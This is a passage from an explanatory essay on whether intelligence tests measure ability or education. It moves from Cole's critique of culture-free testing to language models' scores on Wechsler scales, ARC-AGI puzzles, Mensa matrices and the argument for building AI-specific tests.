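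Austrian results suggest one possible reason for such contradictions. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, which covers 2005 to 2024, reports that scores rose on every subtest while the correlations between subtests weakened. If people are becoming more specialised, different tests will show different trends. Oberleiter and colleagues did not find weaker correlations among 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, but the group was small and highly selected. Its scores rose on most subtests between 1992 and 2016 but fell by about three points a decade on verbal analogies.

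The gains therefore continue in some places, but nobody can now assume that scores will rise by three points a decade. Scores have risen and fallen on both verbal and wordless tests.

### An intelligence test from rural Liberia

The psychologist Michael Cole, who had worked among the Kpelle, concluded that no test could be free of culture. In *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing*, he imagines a West African Binet who tries to identify Kpelle children who need extra teaching. Like the real Binet, this one would choose tasks that adults value and that some children master earlier than others. He would leave out sowing rice, because everyone learns it, but might include naming the leaves used in medicine, interpreting riddles and reciting one's ancestors.

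American children would do terribly on a Kpelle test of leaf names. Cole remarks that more than one American with a doctorate has failed to learn them. A Kpelle psychologist probably wouldn't consider Raven's matrices a neutral alternative, since the Kpelle made few drawings and had no tools for ruling straight lines. Memorising lists of words would seem just as odd to him.

Even this test would miss most of what the Kpelle meant by "clever". An acquaintance told Cole that a farmer could be hardworking or lucky but not clever, because everyone knows how to farm. Clever people won arguments, got others to help them and knew how to deal with strangers. Cole describes an elder who told a story about how he had gained his powers, then posed a riddle. When his listeners accepted the riddle, they also partly accepted his claim to rank above his fellow shamans. An examiner could hardly turn this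 into a test item, because the elder had set the problem himself for that audience.

Cole's argument refutes the claim that a test can be free of culture, but it is weaker against the claim that some tests are fairer than others for a given comparison. Two groups may share enough schooling, games and pictures for a matrix test to work about equally well in both, and researchers can look for evidence of this. Cole shows only that they cannot assume it just because the items contain no words.

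Defenders of testing answer that a test can depend on culture and still be useful, because it predicts how people will do at school or work. Cole accepted much of this, and thought Binet's strategy perfectly reasonable as long as examiners used it to find children who would struggle in the schools the tasks came from. Jensen went further and argued that if scores predict equally well for two groups, the test is probably not biased against either.

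That inference depends on what "equally well" means. Suppose a test understates the ability of everyone in one group by 10 points. The group's scores keep the same order, so their correlation with college grades does not change. *Biased test items and differential validity* gives a similar example in which two groups have identical ability but the test is profoundly biased. The correlations with later performance differ only slightly between the groups, and an ordinary study would have almost no chance of detecting the difference.

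Comparing people with equal scores is more informative. If the test understates one group's ability, that group's members should get better grades than members of the other group with the same scores. In American studies, Black students' college grades have generally been equal to or lower than those of white students with the same test scores. This is serious evidence against a large bias in predicting grades.

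A test's success in predicting grades is weaker evidence about ability, because lectures and examinations may require the same vocabulary and habits as the test. A student whose upbringing lowers her score may get lower grades for the same reason, which will make the prediction look accurate. Similarly, a test of riddles and leaf names might predict quite well which Kpelle children would later win arguments in their village, but it would be a poor guide to how well a child from Chicago can reason.

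## Language models on verbal intelligence tests

Language models are AI systems that answer in text and are trained on far more words than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. If vocabulary depends on exposure, they should do very well on verbal tests, and they do. Their scores have reopened the old dispute about whether such tests measure intelligence or education.

### How a language model learns words

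*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) describes a language model as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program uses the network to predict words in a text, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Suppose a text reads, "The soup was tepid, so she put it back on the stove." To give *stove* a high probability, the network needs parameters that somehow reflect that tepid soup is not hot enough. After training on many sentences containing *tepid*, the parameters reflect most of what a dictionary entry for the word would contain, even if no sentence defined it.

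Verbal tests are the easiest intelligence tests for a language model because the questions and answers are both text. A request to define *tepid* resembles many passages the model processed in training. Building a pattern from blocks requires hands, and a picture puzzle requires a way to convert the image into a form the network can use.

### A children's scale and a chatbot

Earlier AI systems acquired words differently. ConceptNet, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stored facts from web users as links between concepts, such as "a fawn is a deer". In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the fourth version of ConceptNet the verbal part of a Wechsler scale for children aged four to seven. They wrote short programs to turn each question into a database search, and Ohlsson, a psychologist,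 marked the answers using the test manual. They chose this scale because they expected some of its subtests to expose the limits of AI systems at the time. Other programs had already done well on multiple-choice questions about synonyms and analogies.

By the norms for four-year-olds, on which the average subtest score is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, ConceptNet scored 13 for both vocabulary and similarities, 10 for general information, and only 7 for both guessing a thing from clues and answering questions such as why people shake hands. The same answers gave it a verbal IQ of 100 by the norms for age four, 88 for age five and 72 for age seven. ConceptNet is a database, so it has no age to determine which norms apply.

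ConceptNet's mistakes were unlike a child's. The clues in one practice item were that the animal lives in Africa, that the male has a mane and that it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding from their result that the system had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They were right, because a child who can define words as well as ConceptNet did can normally also use the word *cat* as a clue.

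In 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT five verbal subtests from the third edition of the adult Wechsler scale. In the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, Roivainen estimated ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the norm sample. It got the maximum score on similarities and general information, and its definitions were fuller than the manual required.

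The figure of 155 is less exact than it looks because the sample of 2,450 people may not include anyone who scored that high. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 8,000 does. The marking also rewards long answers. Defining "gadget" as "a thing like my phone" earns one point, and defining it as a small device for a specific task earns two. Roivainen once scored lower on the same test and blamed this mainly on giving very brief answers. ChatGPT wrote so much that Roivainen began pressing the button to stop its responses.

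Verbal IQ and Full Scale IQ are closely correlated in people, so Roivainen reasoned from ChatGPT's Verbal IQ that it appeared to be very intelligent by human standards. But when asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, ChatGPT didn't answer "Sebastian" and replied that it could not tell which Sebastian was meant. One riddle is weak evidence, and the larger problem is that the correlation came entirely from people and nobody had shown that it held for language models.

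### The adult Wechsler scale in 2024

*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) could check this because some newer models also accepted images. It tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the fourth edition of the adult scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Advanced took only the subtests that could be put into words. The other six also took the perceptual ones.

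- Verbal comprehension: similarities, vocabulary, information and comprehension.
- Working memory: digit span, arithmetic, and putting mixed letters and numbers in order.
- Perceptual reasoning: matrix reasoning, choosing the pieces that make up a design, balancing pictured scales and finding what is missing from a picture.

The team left out block design and the speed subtests, so they could not calculate a Full Scale IQ. They turned each item into a written prompt with the manual's instructions and example. They left out the rule allowing an examinee to ask for one repetition of a problem, because models often asked for a repetition instead of answering. They kept instructions such as "Listen", to which some models replied "Okay, I'm listening!" Two clinical psychologists marked the answers, and the team used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

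| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The six models' verbal scores were 64 to 89 points above their perceptual scores. Only about 0.2% of the people in the norm sample had gaps that large. Roivainen's inference from verbal to general ability would therefore have failed for all six models.

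The working-memory scores are also hard to compare with a person's. Someone who hears nine digits has to remember them, while a model still has them in its prompt as it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that written prompts gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

Even scores on the verbal subtests did not correlate as they do in people. Gemini Nano, a small model, scored the maximum of 19 on general information but only 4 on vocabulary and 1 on similarities. Most of the larger models also did better on information than on similarities. The researchers took this as a sign that the models retrieved facts better than they reasoned with concepts, which may be true, but eight of the ten models scored between 13 and 15 on similarities, well above the human average of 10.

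### Newer tests and newer models

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. The leading models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on images. No model scored above 20% at finding the missing number in a pattern. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were no longer the newest when the study appeared, so the low numerical scores are a poor guide to current models.

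The study also shows how much a model's score can depend on its instructions. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers tested three modes of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The "creative" mode had an estimated IQ of up to 132, the "precise" mode scored somewhat lower, and the "balanced" mode did worst. The researchers also had models try again after another model criticised their answers. A small model improved after criticism from a large one, but a large model did worse after criticism from a small one.

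Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). They adapted three psychological tests of particular mental abilities and gave each in written and picture versions. In one, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and has to notice from the feedback when the rule changes. The best models matched or exceeded people on the written versions of all three tests, but models generally did worse with pictures. The human groups had only 9 to 11 members, so the comparison with people is rough. The advantage of text over pictures is better supported, since it appeared on all three tests.

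The Wechsler vocabulary subtest had become too easy to separate the best models, so a group that included several of the 2024 researchers wrote a harder one. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 184 words, most of them rare, with five definitions to choose from for each. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest of the six Gemini models compared, got 96% right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, got 99%. The models did about as well on rare words such as *investiture* as on common ones.

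Vocabulary tests depend on people finding rare words harder. Terman's list could rank children because most could define *orange* and few could define *theosophy*, whereas a list of equally easy words could not.

The format of the question also matters. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored in the bottom tenth of adults on the Wechsler vocabulary subtest, where it had to write its own definitions. Its 96% on the harder words came from choosing among definitions already written. The two results are compatible if it could recognise a good definition much more reliably than it could write one that met the manual's standard.

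### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić, an independent researcher in Belgrade, and Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, examined whether language models have anything like the general factor found in people. They took published results for 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The results came from 12 text-only tests that AI developers use, covering everyday reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

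All the tests correlated positively with each other. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores. The correlations were high partly because none of the tests used pictures and several had over a thousand questions, which makes scores very reliable. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than is usual in people. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten other tests.

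Larger models tended to score higher. The number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor, so size accounted for a little over a quarter of the variance in that factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Ilić and Gignac compare this to the link between the density of nerve cells and mental ability in animals. But developers often train larger models on more text, and Ilić and Gignac had no figures for how much. The correlation with size may therefore partly reflect the amount of training text, which is closer to education than to intelligence.

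The general factor has the same ambiguity. If some models simply had more and better training text than others, their scores in history, law and algebra would all be higher, as they might be for children at good schools.

Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor represented general intelligence or "general achievement". Gignac and Szodorai (2024) had argued for the second term in *Defining intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal, and achievement as what someone has attained in a field through instruction or practice. On these definitions, a problem stops measuring intelligence once the test taker has practised problems like it.

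Studies of people support the concern that practice can raise test scores without improving general ability. Two students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours increased their spans to 68 and 82 digits, while most adults manage about seven. A separate study found that practising with digits did not help people remember letters. People who took Raven's matrices three times solved about two more items each time, but researchers attributed such gains to familiarity and better test-taking, not better reasoning.

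Gignac and Szodorai argue that AI developers routinely break the requirement that test problems be new to the test-taker. Some train systems on large sets of matrix puzzles and then test them on the same kind of puzzle. Test questions can also enter a language model's training text by accident. Gignac and Szodorai also point out that language models can write a coherent story yet fail at language tasks people find easy, such as understanding what a speaker implies. This pattern looks more like a collection of trained skills than a general capacity.

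This is a good argument against taking a high score at face value, but the comparison with the digit learners is limited. Their practice improved one narrow skill, while training on text improves models' performance on many tests. Those who call the scores "achievement" can reply that the training text covered all those subjects. To decide between these views, researchers need to test models on problems that the text did not cover.

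In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the harder of the two levels, a system could use only the algorithms it had before its builders saw the questions. Ilić and Gignac, who discuss the proposal, thought language models might already meet this condition to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train them on the tests used to evaluate them. But they added that even recent systems often struggled to apply what they had learned to new cases.

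### Has a language model "only been educated"?

A language model learns its words from its training text, but that does not mean its vocabulary score measures education and not intelligence. Children also learn most of their words from context, which Jensen counted as reasoning, and a model learns words in much the same way during training. If learning words this way is a sign of intelligence in a child, it does not by itself show that a model lacks intelligence.

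The amount of exposure is a better objection. As with two children who have met different numbers of words, a learner with enough exposure can make up for weak inference, and repeated exposure makes the effect much larger. Suppose that a learner has a fixed chance p of working out a word each time it appears, independently of the other times. After n appearances, the chance of knowing the word is

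1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a woman who has a 20% chance of working out a rare word's meaning each time she meets it has a 36% chance of knowing it after two encounters. A system with only a 1% chance each time has a 99% chance of knowing the word after 500 encounters, so it will get a far higher vocabulary score despite being 20 times worse at inference. The same calculation also suggests why models find rare words as easy as common ones, since even a rare word may appear often enough in their training text.

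Vocabulary scores can be used to compare how well learners infer the meanings of new words only if the learners have had similar exposure to language, and language models are trained on far more text than any person reads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal score of 145 therefore shows that it answered verbal questions better than nearly all adults, but not whether it was better at working out what a new word means. A more direct test would put an invented word into a short passage and ask both people and models to define it, so that both had the same exposure to the word.

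Learning from examples can also produce more than remembered answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a network that learned a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, from training on particular sums. The paper calls this "crystallized" understanding and treats a model's capacity to find new principles while answering as a separate question. Language models at the time were usually worse at finding new principles this way.

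### Test questions in the training text

A model's training data may also have included the test itself. This is less likely for the Wechsler scales, because publishers restrict access to the questions, although examiners who paste them into a commercial chatbot make them a little less secret. It is more likely for the test that Abdelkarim and colleagues used. Petrova describes it as a self-scoring test first published in 1996, so its questions had been in print for almost thirty years, and the training data could easily have included copies or discussions of them.

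Leaked questions can raise a model's score. If a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test unaided and has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it will score about 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 instead of 60. Comparing its scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty would show how much memorisation helped.

New questions help less with vocabulary, because a system trained on a large share of the text on the web has already encountered the answers. The item on *investiture* was new in 2026, but dictionaries have defined the word for centuries.

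New reasoning problems are easier to write. For their 2026 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 word problems about balanced scales. In one of the harder ones, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to choose what will balance five rectangles. The relations hold if a heart weighs 8, a square 7, a rectangle 11 and a triangle 13. Five rectangles then weigh 55, so they balance two hearts and three triangles.

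No dictionary contains the answer to an algebra problem. A model may have learned the method from textbooks, but so has a student who solves the problem, and we would still say that the student reasoned. The argument from education therefore shows only that language models' vocabulary scores are poor evidence about whether they can reason, not that they can't.

Gemini 1.5 Flash got 96% of the vocabulary questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99%, so an examiner who looked only at vocabulary would have rated them almost equal. But Gemini 1.5 Flash got only 46% of the written balance problems right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97%.

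## AI systems on puzzles that need no words

Psychologists who distrusted word tests had turned to Raven's matrices, and AI researchers who attributed models' verbal scores to training did much the same. They looked for puzzles that require so little knowledge that a model would gain almost nothing from having trained on large amounts of text. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the best-known collection in 2019, several years before anyone gave ChatGPT a Wechsler test.

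### Buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A programmer can give a computer the same skill without giving it that broader ability to learn, either by writing in the rules of good play or by supplying so many practice games that hardly any position is new.

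One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions needed only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its details, his formula is

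intelligence = difficulty of the skills learned / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a stated range of tasks. "Difficulty" here means how far the situations the system must handle differ from those it has already met.

Suppose systems A and B learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. A needs 50 practice games and B needs 5, but B's developers had already trained it on 10,000 similar games. If only the new games count, B is ten times as efficient. Chollet's definition also includes the earlier training, so if every game counts equally, A is about 200 times as efficient (10,005 / 50).

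*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An old judge who decides hard cases wisely but learns new things slowly would rate poorly under Chollet's definition, yet many people would still call her intelligent.

### A puzzle made of coloured squares

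Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task usually shows three or four pairs of grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Raven's test offers a choice of answers, but in ARC the test taker builds the answer cell by cell, and every cell must be right.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a simple task from the public set. Each grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. If left means red, middle means yellow and right means green, the task might look like this:

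| | Grey cell in the top, middle and bottom rows | Colours of the top, middle and bottom rows |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | left, middle, left | red, yellow, red |
| New grid | right, left, middle | ? |

The answer is green, red, yellow. A dictionary or encyclopedia would not help anyone find it. Chollet thought a typical person could solve most ARC tasks without training.

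Chollet accepted that every test assumes some knowledge, which made him more careful than Cattell, who had called his own test "culture-free". He listed what his ARC puzzles assume: that touching cells can form an object, that an object persists when something covers part of it, and some understanding of counting, simple geometry and purposeful action. He chose ideas that he considered close to innate.

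The list leaves out some of what a solver needs. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the solver has to look for the simplest rule and assume that exactly one answer is right. Other rules often fit the examples too. For the grey-cell task, Beger and colleagues mention a broader rule that divides wider grids into three zones. It fits every example, but nobody would have reason to guess it. People who have been to school know that an examiner wants the obvious rule. Rakmat, who kept the log with the saw, followed a sensible rule that the examiner did not want.

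### From still grids to games

AI systems did poorly for years on the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. In January 2024, *The IQ Test That AI Can't Pass* (2024) reported that every AI method known to have been tried had failed badly. Later that year, OpenAI's model o3 did well enough that Chollet wrote of a breakthrough, though he added that ARC was not an "acid test" for general intelligence in machines. By 2026, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84 to 89% of the public training tasks in the study by Beger and colleagues.

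*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the tasks harder for systems that had beaten the original by using more computing power. People still found it easy, while the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24% of the hidden tasks. Scores have since risen. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed 85% in the results announced on December 4, 2026.

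ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so the player has to make moves, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. In July, *Avances en las pruebas para clasificar a las IAs* (Alvy, 2026) put most models at around 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at almost 8%.

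The low score puzzled OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the software that connected the model to the games. The model's score tripled after the company changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions instead of losing track of them. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

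ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and the others come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
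|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, or connecting software. This is right in the sense that the model was the same in both set-ups, but ARC Prize says the harness only lets a model reuse its own earlier work. People playing the same game remember why they made their last move, so the set-up with the harness is arguably closer to how people take the test. The standard set-up is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike.

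GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. If we count only experience inside the game, it learned more efficiently than most people. Chollet's formula would also count what the model gained from training and what the person gained from years of handling objects and playing games. He thought that measuring prior knowledge in full was generally impractical, so we cannot tell from this result whether the model or the person is more intelligent by his definition.

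### Public and unpublished matrices

The website Tracking AI gives models puzzles much closer to Raven's and converts the results to IQs. It uses a public online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. Training data could easily include those questions, so Maxim Lott, who runs the tests, wrote another set and kept it off the internet. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 public questions right and also led the other models on Lott's new ones.

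In 2025 its successor o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports. We would expect such a gap if o3's training data included some of the public questions, although Lott's questions may also have been harder for models in some other way. By spring 2026 the top public scores were between 141 and 145, according to VentureBeat.

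The unpublished test is therefore more interesting. In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it, becoming the first models to score above 130. Claude Fable 5 scored 130 (ranking from ETtoday, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*, 2026). These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

If Lott's questions stayed secret, memorised answers cannot explain the rise from 116 to 136. Practice on similar puzzles could still explain it, since the web is full of matrices with explained solutions. Practice also raises people's scores on Raven's test without an equal gain in other abilities.

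### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

Some models can process only text, so a tester has to describe a picture puzzle to them in words. According to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), text-only models filled the top ten places on Tracking AI's Mensa ranking in June 2025, and models that took the questions as images did worse.

Describing a puzzle in words does part of the solver's work. The phrase "a black square with five dots" already separates shade, shape and number, which someone looking at the picture must do unaided. A text-only model's score therefore partly reflects the work of the person who wrote the description. This objection is weaker for the newest models on this test, since the version of GPT-5.6 that read images also scored 136.

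Testers often give ARC-style puzzles to models as rows of digits, with a number for each colour. If 0 is black and 5 is grey, a grey cell followed by two black ones becomes 5 0 0. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added pictures to puzzles in this form. The pictures helped the models little and sometimes lowered their accuracy. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

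Most people would have the opposite experience. A diagonal line across a 30-by-30 grid is obvious in colour but very hard to see among 900 digits. A person given the picture and a model given the digits are therefore taking different tests, even though the puzzle is the same. Keston and Jimenez found a similar problem with the Stanford-Binet, on which the same children's average IQs differed by 14 points between English and Spanish.

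### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a set of 544 questions, in text and pictures, that most people find easy. In one picture question, the test-taker must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

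The questions come in groups of four close variants to test whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right, and does so every time. A child who can count the mugs in one photograph can normally count them in the next.

The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got every variant right every time in only 85.8% of the families, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4%. Chance explains some of this drop, since a model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is still more useful to anyone who wants to rely on a model, because it shows that even the top five make at least one mistake in about one family in seven.

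These rates don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Clever people would also look bad on a test made of easy questions chosen because such people get them wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with picture puzzles than with text and symbols, presumably because a model that has misread the picture goes on to reason from the wrong facts. Psychologists had hoped that using pictures to test people would remove the advantage of education and leave reasoning, but for these models pictures add the difficulty of perceiving them correctly. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may be good at counting but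 bad at seeing, so a low score on a picture puzzle could reflect poor perception or poor reasoning.

### Novelty and practice

The results on ARC are evidence against the claim that models only repeat what they were taught. The competition tasks were hidden, and the entries ran without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Nobody trained it on the test games, so it had no learned solutions to reproduce. Instead, it tests a guess about the rules with a short run of moves, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

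Recent mathematics provides stronger evidence than the puzzles. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize linked the abilities their games require to those behind this work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. No training text contained that proof.

A less flattering reading of the scores is that developers have trained their systems in this skill too. According to published accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC's public tasks. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but once a test becomes famous, developers can practise its format even if they never see the hidden tasks. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year partly because thousands of teams were working on that kind of puzzle.

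Some very limited systems also do respectably. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a program that has no neural network. Neither system could define *tepid* or explain how a bridge is like a ladder. This supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The results also fit Chollet's definition rather well, since both systems achieved a good deal with very little data.

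Beger and colleagues tested more directly whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways. In the grey-cell task, that would mean:

- writing a program that applies the rule to any such grid;
- deciding which of five new pairs follow the rule;
- inventing a new pair;
- repairing a pair that breaks the rule;
- working backwards from the coloured rows to the grey cells.

The five models solved 63 to 89% of the public tasks in the ordinary way, but did all five of these things on only 21 to 58%. On 50 newly written tasks, the figure fell to between 1 and 8%.

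If practice had raised the scores on the old tasks, scores would be expected to fall on new ones, as they did. But the new tasks were probably also harder. The researchers kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and they did not measure how often ordinary people could do all five things. The models mostly ran with little time to reason and were several months old when the paper appeared.

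A comparison within the same model is harder to explain away. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer when it had to use the rule in another way. Of these wrong answers on the public tasks, 79% contradicted the model's own program, so the model had found the rule but failed to apply it.

Researchers could separate general learning from practice by training one copy of a model on grid puzzles, leaving another untrained, and comparing the two on problems of a different kind. ARC-AGI-4 may provide a rougher test. The foundation plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just finding a hidden rule. If models have become better at learning in general, they should do fairly well on it from the start, provided the software lets them keep their reasoning. If developers have mostly prepared them for the older formats, scores should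 start low and rise as the laboratories practise.

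## The proposal to stop giving human tests to AI systems

Practice and training text both make a model's score hard to interpret. Some researchers think the problem starts earlier, with the decision to give a machine a test made for people. In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

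The argument begins with how psychologists build a test. They choose a trait, write items that should reflect it, and give the items to a sample of the people the test is for. They check whether the answers vary together as their theory predicts, replace items that don't fit, and try again. An examiner can turn a new person's answers into a score only after this process, and the score is meaningful only for people like those in the sample.

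An examiner who gives a test to a new group has to show again that the score reflects the trait. The items may relate to the trait differently in that group, or the trait may not exist there in the same form. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody has shown this for language models. A model's IQ score, whether 60 or 140, is therefore not yet evidence of low or high intelligence.

They also show how easily a model can look human by accident. Suppose a personality test asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that they are talkative and that they are quiet. A program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first item and 2 on the second, because agreeing that one is quiet counts against being outgoing, so its average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a program that gives the same answer regardless of the question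 could score like an ordinary person.

### One questionnaire, a hundred times

Sühr and colleagues tested measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same in different groups, with a questionnaire on personality. They modelled each answer as

answer = constant + loading × trait + noise

where the loading shows how strongly the answer reflects the trait. One item asks whether the person is inventive. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the differences in their answers. When the researchers put the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait accounted for about 6%.

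This evidence is weaker than it looks because a hundred runs of one model, unlike a hundred people, differ only through randomness in word selection. If one woman filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and we would have no reason to expect them to show the pattern that psychologists find between different people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they did so because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be.

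### A newly arrived immigrant and a language model

The argument resembles an interpreter's objection to Goddard at Ellis Island. A man who had just landed answered translated questions, and Goddard compared his result with norms from children who had grown up in America. Those norms did not apply to the man, even though the questions had been translated.

The comparison between the immigrant and a language model fails in several places. Nobody doubted that the immigrant had a memory and could reason. A psychologist could have built norms by testing his neighbours at home, or tested him again after five years in New York. With a language model, it is uncertain whether the trait exists at all, and there is no obvious comparable group from which to build norms. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

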